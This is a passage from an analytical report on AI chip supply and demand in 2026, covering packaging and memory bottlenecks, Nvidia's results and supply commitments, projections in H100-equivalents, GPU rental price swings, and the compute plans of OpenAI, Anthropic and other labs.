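Other companies can do some of the packaging. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it is buying more packaging from Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries. Intel offers a rival process called EMIB. AsiaAI.FYI advises Western chip designers to expect packaging to remain a bottleneck through at least 2028 and to line up several suppliers. It also recommends tracking how many of TSMC's Arizona-made wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

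Packaging lines need substrates, and substrate capacity takes longer to expand. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to raise its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. The first of the new capacity should start production in the second half of 2027, and the full capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028. Packages that use substrates from the last part of the expansion will mostly reach data centres in 2029.

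### Memory

Nvidia's orders are the best sign of how scarce memory has become. Its commitments to buy supplies and reserve factory capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July 2026, mainly because it bought more memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Of that total, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion the following year, $88 billion the year after, and $12 billion later.

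Part of the increase reflects higher prices, so doubling spending on memory buys enough for less than twice as many chips. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* in August 2026, finance chief Colette Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would go higher in 2027. She said the AI build-out was causing much of the shortage.

*What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) concludes that memory is the biggest constraint Nvidia cited. That is a fair reading, though Nvidia was less definite. When an analyst asked for the key constraint, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, talked about demand and the long lead times for land and power. He also said that the whole supply chain was "running flat out". There is stronger evidence that memory is the main constraint: Nvidia had to lower its profit forecast because of memory, whereas TSMC beat its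 packaging target for 2026.

A memory shortage affects pretraining less than reinforcement learning and serving models to customers, which both require generating a lot of text. If designers respond by putting less HBM on each chip, total supply measured in H100e could keep rising while the capacity to generate rollouts and answers grows more slowly.

### Servers, buildings and power

The wait for a finished server depends on who is ordering. A sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners told Martin that Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro, which keeps some models in stock, could ship in about two. A director at another firm had to explain waits of eight to 12 months to corporate customers.

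*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. By mid-November, Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Faster installation adds usable capacity even if chip production stays the same. If chipmakers sell 10 million H100e per quarter, getting each chip running a month sooner adds about 3 million H100e to the total in use at any time.

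Data centres have the longest lead times. Huang said companies often have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments at a site in Ohio with about 4.25 GW of capacity. Nvidia expects the first buildings to be ready in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Some of that capacity will therefore come too late to train a model before the end of 2028.

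The plans for the Ohio site also show how much power the next chips will need and how much they will cost. Nvidia expects each generation installed there to consist of about 1.5 million GPUs and to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That works out to 2.8 kilowatts and $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including its share of networking and other equipment.

Power could become the tightest constraint in some places before it does worldwide. A company that lacks chips can look for other suppliers or pay more, but one that has chips and lacks power can do little except rent space from someone else, and many of the sites it could rent already have tenants. This favors companies that signed leases in 2024 and 2025.

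### Nvidia's results and forecasts

Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, just over twice the figure a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that. The company had forecast revenue of $108 billion. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the next quarter and has raised its growth forecast for fiscal year 2028, which runs from early 2027 to early 2028, from 70% to 75%.

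Its supply commitments have grown much faster than its sales:

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $57 billion |
| January 2026 | $95 billion | $68 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $116 billion |

The first two commitment figures come from Fortune (2026), and the last comes from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

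In August, Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2028, but the company expected growth of only 70% because it couldn't get enough supplies. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year. With the $130 billion forecast included, Nvidia's revenue for the current fiscal year is about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would raise that to $742 billion, and a doubling would raise it to $848 billion. The shortfall Nvidia described is therefore still about $106 billion, even after the higher forecast.

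That shortfall is a seller's estimate. Nvidia gains if customers order early and if investors expect sales to keep rising. Customers who fear rationing often ask for more than they need, since they risk little by forecasting too high. They may also tell several suppliers about the same planned data centre, and each supplier would then count the demand as its own.

Nvidia also helps finance some of this demand. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, and it expects labs that rely on its financial support to provide about a quarter of its business next year. A quarter of $742 billion is about $185 billion, which is well over the whole shortfall. If Nvidia or its lenders withdrew that support, other customers might take the chips, but the queue would be much shorter. Fortune (2026) reported that investors were uneasy about how circular these deals were.

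Kress answered that independent lenders judge each deal on its merits and that Nvidia could redeploy the equipment to other customers. Nvidia's own purchases are also better evidence of demand than its customers' forecasts, because the company would lose heavily if it had ordered $390 billion of supplies that it couldn't use. The waits that resellers describe also suggest that demand is real. Rental prices are more independent evidence, since they show what users will pay for chips that are already running.

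However, the commitments don't guarantee the growth. Producing $742 billion of goods at the profit margin Nvidia expects would cost about $200 billion, but in July the company had committed only $87 billion for that fiscal year. Nvidia will also use some supplies it bought earlier, and it has since signed another $111 billion of commitments. Still, the 75% forecast probably depends on supplies that Nvidia had not secured in July.

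### From dollars to H100-equivalents

To convert spending into computing power, start with how fast spending grows and how much more computing each dollar buys every year. Suppose spending rises 70% a year and each dollar buys 30% more H100e:

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

Yearly sales of computing power would then grow about 2.2-fold each year. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, including around 13 million that year. They would sell about 29 million in 2026 and 64 million in 2027, bringing total sales to 49 million by the end of 2026 and about 112 million by the end of 2027.

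Epoch AI's measured trend is slightly faster, at 2.5-fold a year, and Nvidia's accounts support that rate for 2026. Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year is on course to rise 96%, and 1.96 × 1.3 is about 2.5. The stock at the end of 2026 is therefore probably nearer 53 million H100e than 49 million. For 2027, spending growth of about 70% looks more realistic. Nvidia expects capital spending by the five largest cloud companies to rise about 63%, from nearly $800 billion to $1.3 trillion, and its own forecast is 75%.

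Memory prices affect the second factor, the improvement in value. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75% to 72–73% in fiscal 2028, even though it is raising prices from the first quarter. For example, suppose a system sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. If the price rises by 10% and the margin falls to 72.5%, the system sells for $110 and costs about $30 to make. The buyer and Nvidia then share the cost of more expensive memory.

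A price rise of 10% would reduce the year's improvement in value from 30% to 18%, and the growth in yearly sales from 2.2-fold to 2.0-fold. The table shows how this and other assumptions change the total ever sold, in millions of H100e:

| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend of 2.5-fold a year continues | 53 | 134 | 337 |
| Spending up 70% and value up 30% each year | 49 | 112 | 253 |
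| The same, but prices step up 10% in 2027 | 49 | 106 | 234 |
| The same, but value stops improving after 2026 | 49 | 98 | 181 |

Even if value stopped improving, the total at the end of 2027 would be only 13% lower than in the second row, because chips already sold make up half of it. At the end of 2028, the total would be 28% lower.

The improvement from one Nvidia generation to the next is another check on the 30%. Nvidia estimates its potential revenue per gigawatt of data centre at $18 billion for Hopper and $25 billion for Blackwell. Using the power figures from the first section, a gigawatt powers about 0.69 million H100e of Hopper chips or 1.21 million of Blackwell. The price per H100e therefore fell from about $26,000 to $21,000, and each dollar bought 27% more computing. That gain took a whole generation, so 30% every year assumes that new generations keep arriving quickly or that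 buyers find cheaper chips elsewhere.

For Vera Rubin the figure is $40 billion per gigawatt, which includes more networking, CPUs and specialised inference chips. To be 30% better value, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin would need to hold about 2.1 times as many H100e as a gigawatt of Blackwell. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin generates 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the last version of Blackwell. If the real gain is even a small part of that, H100e will understate how much the new racks add to inference capacity.

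Higher revenue per gigawatt also means that a 75% rise in revenue requires a smaller percentage rise in new power capacity. The data-centre equipment Nvidia sells this fiscal year would fill about 15 GW, mostly at Blackwell's revenue per gigawatt. If data centres keep their 93% share of sales, next year's equipment would fill about 17 GW at Vera Rubin's rate. That estimate is probably too low, because customers who buy less of Nvidia's other equipment will need more power per dollar spent.

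Packaging capacity provides a physical check on the same forecast. Yearly sales can grow 2.2-fold in 2027 if each wafer that TSMC packages yields 13% to 34% more computing power than in 2026, which a new generation of chips should make possible. In 2028, each wafer would have to yield about 60% to 65% more, unless Amkor, Siliconware and Intel take on much more of the packaging. The 2028 totals in the top two rows of the table therefore depend on packaging capacity beyond TSMC's known plans.

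The totals include retired chips, but this makes little difference because all the accelerators sold before 2025 add up to about 7 million H100e, or 6% of the total in the second row at the end of 2027. The delay between sale and use matters more. With a lag of one quarter, about 21 million of the 112 million H100e sold by then would not yet be running.

### Chips from other designers

Google's TPU is already a large part of the supply. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, roughly a quarter of what the 2.2-fold path implies for all chip companies that quarter. Amazon is expanding too. It launched its 3nm Trainium3 chip in December 2025 and by September 2026 had won more of TSMC's 3nm capacity for its chip unit, Annapurna.

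AMD scheduled its MI450 generation for the second half of 2026. OpenAI is designing a chip called Jalapeño, and an analyst on Nvidia's August call noted that OpenAI has compared it favourably with Blackwell. OpenAI and Broadcom announced a joint chip programme in October 2025, with plans to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029, so most of the programme's volume will come in 2027 and later.

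Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August 2026. The system brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, about 19% of data-centre revenue, so most of the chips customers received were still Blackwells. Vera Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. If Feynman arrives late in 2028, few of its chips will be running by year-end. Labs' computing power in 2028 will come mainly from Blackwell, the two versions of Vera Rubin, and the TPUs and Trainiums of the same period.

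These alternatives make the labs less dependent on Nvidia and its prices. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a company that designs its own chip can save money even if the chip is somewhat worse. But if memory or packaging limits total production, lower prices change who can afford chips without increasing the number made. They also leave buyers with more money to bid for the next batch of memory.

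Most alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs need the same scarce parts. TPUs, Trainiums and AMD's accelerators all use HBM, and TSMC makes nearly all of their processors. AMD has announced 432 GB of HBM for each MI450, 50% more than the 288 GB on a Rubin GPU. Switching from Nvidia to AMD would therefore use more HBM per chip, although it might give better value on jobs that need a lot of memory. Nvidia's large advance orders can also leave less for rivals, and Martin argues that its financial strength is adding to the industry's shortages.

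Groq's inference chips avoid the memory shortage because they keep a model's weights in memory built into the processor, so they need no HBM. Nvidia began a partnership with Groq in 2025 and started selling the chips in racks in the summer of 2026. But the built-in memory takes up a lot of silicon, and Huang said the chips would produce far fewer tokens in total, at a higher cost per token, in exchange for very fast replies. He expected the vast majority of data centres to use only Vera Rubin.

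Packaging chips outside TSMC may increase supply more than switching to chips from a different designer. Packaging a TPU or Trainium at Intel or Amkor frees capacity on TSMC's packaging lines, although the chip still needs HBM and usually a TSMC wafer. Chinese producers are the main source of accelerators made outside TSMC, but US export rules and their own limited output keep them from adding much to the supply available to American labs.

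## Were AI chips scarce or in surplus at the end of 2026?

AI chips were still scarce at the end of 2026, though less so than in October. Renting an Nvidia B200, a widely used Blackwell chip, cost about four times as much in late November as in early March. But some capacity had become easier to find, mainly small clusters, older chips, and servers with no data centre to go into. It is harder to tell whether large training clusters were getting cheaper too, because the main public price indexes don't track them separately.

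### How companies rent chips

A company that needs a few servers can rent them on demand, by the hour, and stop at any time. One that needs guaranteed capacity signs a contract for one month to five years, and typically pays a quarter of the price in advance if the contract is one of the longer ones. The sellers are hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and neoclouds (younger firms, such as CoreWeave, that mostly rent out AI chips).

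Long contracts usually cost less per hour than on-demand rental because they reduce the owner's risk of idle machines. But in the spring of 2026, the price-tracking firm Silicon Data found that some buyers were paying more than the on-demand price to lock in future supply (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The price of a long contract also depends on what chips are likely to cost to rent later. Suppose buyers and sellers expect hourly rents of $9 this year, $7 next year and $5 the year after. A fair price for a three-year contract is then $7 an hour. If news of extra supply lowers the forecasts for the second and third years to $4 and $2, the fair price falls 29% to $5, although today's hourly rent hasn't changed.

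Rents for small clusters can also fall while rents for large ones rise. Pretraining needs thousands of chips on one fast network, usually in one building. If large clusters became cheaper per chip than small ones, owners would divide them among small tenants until the prices evened out. But when large clusters are scarce, nobody can make one by combining spare servers in 20 different places.

### From shortage to price cuts

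AI chips were severely scarce in early 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that also helps labs find chips to rent, compares the search for chips to booking a seat on the last flight out. Contract prices for an H100 rose from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and from February no H100s were available to rent on demand. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays' summary in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*.

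Newer chips rose faster. Ornn, a company that publishes indexes of actual rental deals, recorded these hourly prices for the B200:

| Date in 2026 | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| April | $4.95 |
| Late August | about $6.10 |
| 8 November (peak) | about $9.95 |
| 24 November | $9.07 |

The August and peak prices are calculated from the percentage changes that Ornn reported. The investor Tunguz noticed in April that the price tended to jump when new frontier models were released.

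Rents for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, were the first to fall, in mid-October. Rents for the B200 peaked on 8 November and those for the older H200 on 11 November. On 24 November SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", as quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A few weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had found that rents were still rising.

The client note's main example was SpaceX, which had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. The fullest account of the note is *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), which reposts a story by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were scarce, and after the cut they paid about the same as Anthropic and Google. SpaceX rents mostly on short contracts and expects a large delivery of new Nvidia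 chips in 2027, so it has more reason than most owners to fill its machines quickly. It may also have been catching up with the market, since Ornn's B300 price had already dropped from about $14.30 to $10.87.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price of $6.53. Neither company had confirmed this by 27 November, and Anthropic's reason was unclear, according to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報).

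These H200s equal about 4% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, which has grown since. At $5 an hour each, they would bring in about $180 million a month, while Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Anthropic had also been paying much more for short-term chips than for long-term ones, so it had an ordinary financial reason to drop some of the short-term ones.

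The rest of the deal matters more, and the two sides describe its future differently. An Anthropic executive told analysts in November that the SpaceX leases would not run past the middle of 2027. Elon Musk says Anthropic told him it would very probably keep renting, and on a much larger scale. The initial terms of some contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Notice given at the end of March would end a lease in late June, which fits the executive's account, but Anthropic could still decide to keep renting.

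The largest reported price fall came at the end of the month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". The summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) says multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% in a few weeks. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who described startups quietly reselling servers they had rented.

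### Why the price measures differ

The reported falls range from 9% to 40% because they cover different chips, periods and kinds of lease:

| What the measure covers | Change |
|---|---|
| B200, on demand (Ornn) | Down 8.8%, 8–24 November |
| H200, on demand (Ornn) | Down 16%, 11–24 November |
| B300, on demand (Ornn) | Down 24%, mid-October to 24 November |
| Small Blackwell clusters, SpaceX's asking price | Down 20–35% |
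| B200s and B300s on a three- to five-year lease, one buyer | 20% below the October average |
| Some multi-year contracts for advanced chips (The Information) | Down 30–40% in a few weeks |

The 20% figure comes from Eugene Cheah, chief executive of the startup Featherless AI, who had just obtained such a lease. It is only one deal, but it suggests that falls of 30–40% were not universal.

Asking prices can also differ a lot from what renters pay. In mid-October, one index of H100 deals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from only 36 listings.

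SemiAnalysis's composite index combines prices from many sellers every hour and gives hyperscalers the most weight. For the H100, it also gradually blends in surveys of contract prices, which prevents sudden jumps but makes the index slow to reflect price changes. From October 2025 to March 2026, the midpoint of the contract price range rose 38%, yet the composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. Someone who watched only the composite would have missed one of the worst shortages of the AI boom, and could similarly miss a surplus.

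Price levels from different indexes are therefore hard to compare, and changes within one index are a safer guide. Ornn's H200 price in November was more than twice the H100 price in the October deals index, although the chips have the same arithmetic speed and differ mainly in memory. Extra demand for memory may explain some of the gap, but the indexes probably also cover different kinds of contract.

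Implied GPU rental prices were mixed in the week to 28 November. The B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100 and H200 also gained, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week doesn't establish a recovery, but three of the four prices would be unlikely to rise in a market with a large general surplus.

### Testing the explanations

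Analysts and brokers have offered several explanations for the fall, which imply different things for large clusters:

| Explanation | Prediction for large training clusters |
|---|---|
| A new US rule released chips | Rents fall first at overseas sites that Chinese labs used, and later in the US |
| Lenders became stricter | Little change now, but higher rents later if companies build fewer clusters |
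| Data centres are unfinished | Rents rise, because there are chips but not enough buildings to run them in |
| Startups rented too much | Almost no change, since most startups resell small blocks |
| Demand for AI fell | Rents fall, with a delay while current contracts last |
| Buyers expect far more supply in 2027 | Long leases get cheaper, but clusters available at once may not |

The US rule limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which frees some of those chips for other customers. Before the rule took effect, Nvidia had begun restricting overseas rentals to Chinese companies with a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Chip sellers then told neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting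 cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

The timing fits reasonably well. Downing's article appeared on 9 November, between the peaks in B200 and H200 rents, though B300 rents had been falling for weeks by then. Black-market prices for B300 racks also jumped to $2.8 million as Chinese buyers' other options ran short. That prices rose for Chinese buyers while rents fell elsewhere is good evidence that the restrictions moved supply from Chinese buyers to others. Without a public count of the chips involved, it's hard to say how much of the fall in rents this explains. The effect should be temporary, since it is a one-off transfer in a market that is still growing.

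**Lending to neoclouds tightened.** Many neoclouds borrow to buy GPUs and use the chips as collateral. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* explains that most banks still require a tenant with a strong credit rating, or a guarantee from a company that has one. By November, CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to a record low and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's lending arm was refusing credit to specialist AI cloud startups. A neocloud that can't borrow cancels its orders, which leaves server makers with unsold stock. A neocloud that is short of cash may also cut rents to fill its existing machines.

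Lower rents then reduce the chips' value as collateral, so the next loan is smaller. Lenders may have tightened partly because they saw rents falling, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Over a year or two, tighter lending should push rents up by reducing the number of chips available to rent.

Tenants can't use servers without power and cooling, so delays in building data centres can cause unsold servers and high rents at the same time. These delays help explain the unsold servers in The Information's headline, but they don't directly explain why rents fell for chips that were already running.

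During the shortage, many buyers could get chips only by signing longer leases than they wanted. A developer that trains in bursts still pays for its servers between runs, and it can recover some of the cost by reselling the idle time. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such reseller, a well-known startup that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its AI business. Companies can have spare capacity like this even when their use of chips is growing. The evidence is a few brokers' accounts without volumes, so it supports little more than an effect on small, short leases.

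Most of the evidence for a fall in demand comes from Ramp, a company that handles business spending for tens of thousands of US firms. The price these firms paid per token fell 41% between March and early September (Roytburg 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). For a while, greater use more than made up for the lower price, and Ramp's measure of business spending on tokens rose 42% in July. It rose only 1.5% in August and September together, and 1.65% in October. Ramp's economist told Phillips (2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*) that the heaviest users slowed down the most because cheap models had become good enough for much of their work.

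This slowdown in spending doesn't necessarily mean that chip use fell. In the month to mid-November, the number of tokens rose 27% and spending rose 12%. Ramp's data also leave out consumers, foreign companies and the labs' own research, which takes about half or more of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic. But slower spending could reduce chip demand later. From late August to late November, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's price per token fell by almost half. A lab can't keep paying more for chips and charging less per token unless efficiency improves fast enough to cover the difference.

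**New supply in 2027.** JPMorgan estimated in June that chip companies would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. SpaceX alone plans to add about 10 GW of capacity in 2027 to the 2.5–3 GW it expects to have by the end of 2026. Someone signing a three-year lease has to allow for this new supply, unlike someone renting for a week, which is probably the best explanation for why some multi-year rents fell 30–40% while on-demand B200 rents fell only 9%. The expectation of more supply would also remove the premium that buyers paid in the spring to lock in supply.

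The most likely explanation combines several of these causes. In November, the US rule and the first resales added supply just as buyers were beginning to expect plenty of chips in 2027, and weaker neoclouds could no longer borrow enough to keep buying. A general fall in demand would have lowered on-demand rents further and reduced the number of tokens, but neither had happened by late November.

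### Are large clusters different?

Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said that only clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper. He said rents for large, fully networked training clusters were rising, sometimes considerably, and that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was also going up.

This is plausible, since many small surpluses don't add up to a large cluster. But Musk is selling the clusters he describes. Anthropic accounted for nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and it will soon be able to leave its contracts. The average price he cites could also rise without any given cluster becoming more expensive, if SpaceX rents out more Blackwells at $12 and fewer H200s at $6.50.

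No independent figures settle the matter. Ornn's published prices and SemiAnalysis's composite are broken down by chip model, not by cluster size. SemiAnalysis put SpaceX's price for its large customers at roughly $10–12, the same as for small clusters after the cut, but large customers may have agreed to those prices months earlier. Large clusters are commonly rented on multi-year contracts, so the reported fall of 30–40% is evidence against Musk's claim, at least for leases that run well beyond 2027. The claim and the reported fall could both be right if clusters available immediately were becoming more expensive while buyers paid less for later years.

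### How Nvidia can be short of supply while rents fall

Nvidia said in August that it couldn't meet all the demand it expected for the coming year, and in November it raised its growth forecast. Other sellers agree. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, and CoreWeave's chief executive says demand is growing faster than the industry can build. A senior Goldman Sachs trader, however, considers oversupply the biggest risk over the next few years, ahead of power and permits.

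Nvidia's shortage and the rental surplus involve different goods and different buyers. Nvidia is mostly taking orders for systems that will arrive in 2027, and its largest buyers can pay without borrowing. The rental market offers chips that are already running, many from older generations. If a neocloud loses its financing, it drops out of Nvidia's queue and may leave a reseller with unsold servers, while Microsoft or Google still wants more Vera Rubin racks than Nvidia can deliver.

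Rents were also still very high relative to the cost of the hardware. Nvidia's estimate of $25 billion in revenue per gigawatt of Blackwell works out to about $52,000 per GPU, at 2,090 watts each. A B200 that rents for $9.07 an hour, 80% of the time, brings in about $64,000 a year, so it would cover Nvidia's price in about ten months. If rents fell another 40%, it would take 16 months. The owner also has to pay for the building, electricity and interest, and long contracts bring in less per hour, but if chips had been sitting idle, competition between owners would have pushed rents much lower. SemiAnalysis also expects new Blackwell projects to remain profitable, assuming the GB300 rents for about $12 an hour, which is within the range of SpaceX's reduced prices.

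Falling rents could still eventually reduce Nvidia's sales, because they leave neoclouds with less money for their next order. Frontier labs can use some of the surplus to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning (RL), since this doesn't require one large cluster. A few clusters of 3,000 or 4,000 GPUs would match the 8,576 that Reflection used for Beam's rollouts. If RL keeps growing as a share of training, labs will have more reason to rent small clusters, and the gap Musk describes between small and large clusters should narrow.

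## How are the leading labs planning for compute, and can their growth last?

If their suppliers deliver, OpenAI and Anthropic will each have roughly 10 GW of capacity by the end of 2027, at least five times what they had at the end of 2025. They can probably keep growing faster than the rest of the industry until some time in 2028. After that, their growth will depend on total chip supply, which is likely to slightly more than double each year, and on whether their revenue rises fast enough for investors and lenders to keep funding them.

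### Capacity and plans

| Lab | H100e in use, end of 2025 (median) | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | About $50bn of compute in 2026; "low double-digit" GW in 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Depends on how Google divides its chips |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | $895bn of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta's own chips, plus large cloud contracts |
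| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Colossus 2 to grow to about 1.4 million H100e, part of it for tenants |

OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, from about 103,000 H100e to 1.74 million, because newer chips do more computation per watt. In May, Epoch AI cited outside estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW at the end of 2026. Vladimir Nesov thinks such estimates include the chips that cloud companies use to sell the labs' models, and that each lab will control only 3–4 GW. His figure is the better guide to training capacity, since a lab can't train on chips that a cloud company is using to serve its own customers.

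OpenAI keeps raising its forecast of what it will spend on compute by 2030. It told investors in February 2026 that it would spend $600 billion, and by July it had raised the forecast to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. An investor presentation from July puts the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

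Most of the money will go to cloud companies, but OpenAI has also started to develop its own sites because Stargate, its joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle, has made slow progress. The Chinese journalist 史 (2026) lists the main contracts in *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) covers the complex in Ohio, and Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) covers a smaller contract for AMD chips. Cordle's investor newsletter, *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap*, describes Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google, and Forlini's article on the prospectus describes Anthropic's other two.

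| Lab | Supplier or site | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250bn | No published schedule |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 6 GW | Mostly still in development in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138bn, including 2 GW of Trainium | Eight years |
| OpenAI | Pike County, Ohio | Up to about 8 GW | First 0.8 GW by 2028 |
| OpenAI | Its own site in Georgia | 3.2 GW | 2028 to 2032 |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 0.46 GW of AMD chips | Six years |
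| Anthropic | Google | $200bn | Five years |
| Anthropic | Amazon | $100bn, up to 5 GW | Ten years |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | To 2029, with early exits |
| Anthropic | Leases for its own dedicated sites | $125.2bn | Five years |

OpenAI's contracts total nearly 20 GW, excluding Microsoft's, but the Ohio and Georgia sites will supply little before the end of 2028. Anthropic may get more of its capacity sooner. Broadcom told investors to expect 5 GW of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026).

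Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, well above the $542–567 billion that Forlini counted in the first version of the prospectus. About half, $447.5 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Contracts without fixed amounts could add another $150–175 billion.

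Google, Meta and SpaceX own their chips, so they can choose between using them and renting them out, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably used less than half. Google also sells capacity to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which compete with DeepMind. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that such suppliers could put their own needs first. Even Google has fewer chips than it wants and has been renting some from SpaceX.

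Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that about half of its compute went to frontier AI and half to choosing which posts and advertisements to show users. Meta has since given its frontier lab higher priority and signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which add to the demand for rented chips.

SpaceX began renting out compute partly because its own lab was using its chips inefficiently. Parekh notes that Colossus 1 reportedly ran at 11% utilisation while training Grok, compared with more than 40% at rival labs. At 11%, its 280,000 H100e did as much work as 77,000 would at 40%. SpaceX could therefore give up the site with little loss to its own research, and Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for it and part of Colossus 2.

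### Long contracts or short ones

Anthropic's compute shortage began with a forecast that was far too low. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had planned for tenfold growth, but in early 2026 revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that he was also wary of buying too much, because he would rather lose customers for a while than ruin the company's margins with unused chips. When Anthropic capped customers' usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

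Anthropic's caution then raised its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it named as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss. The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But compute costs also rose relative to revenue, from 48 cents per dollar in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

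Paying extra for short contracts can still make sense. Suppose a chip costs $1 an hour on a long contract, which a lab pays whether or not it needs the chip, and $1.50 on a short one, which it pays only if the need arises. Waiting is then cheaper on average if the chance of needing the chip is below two in three. This calculation leaves out the revenue a lab loses when it can't find a chip at any price, as happened to H100 renters in the spring.

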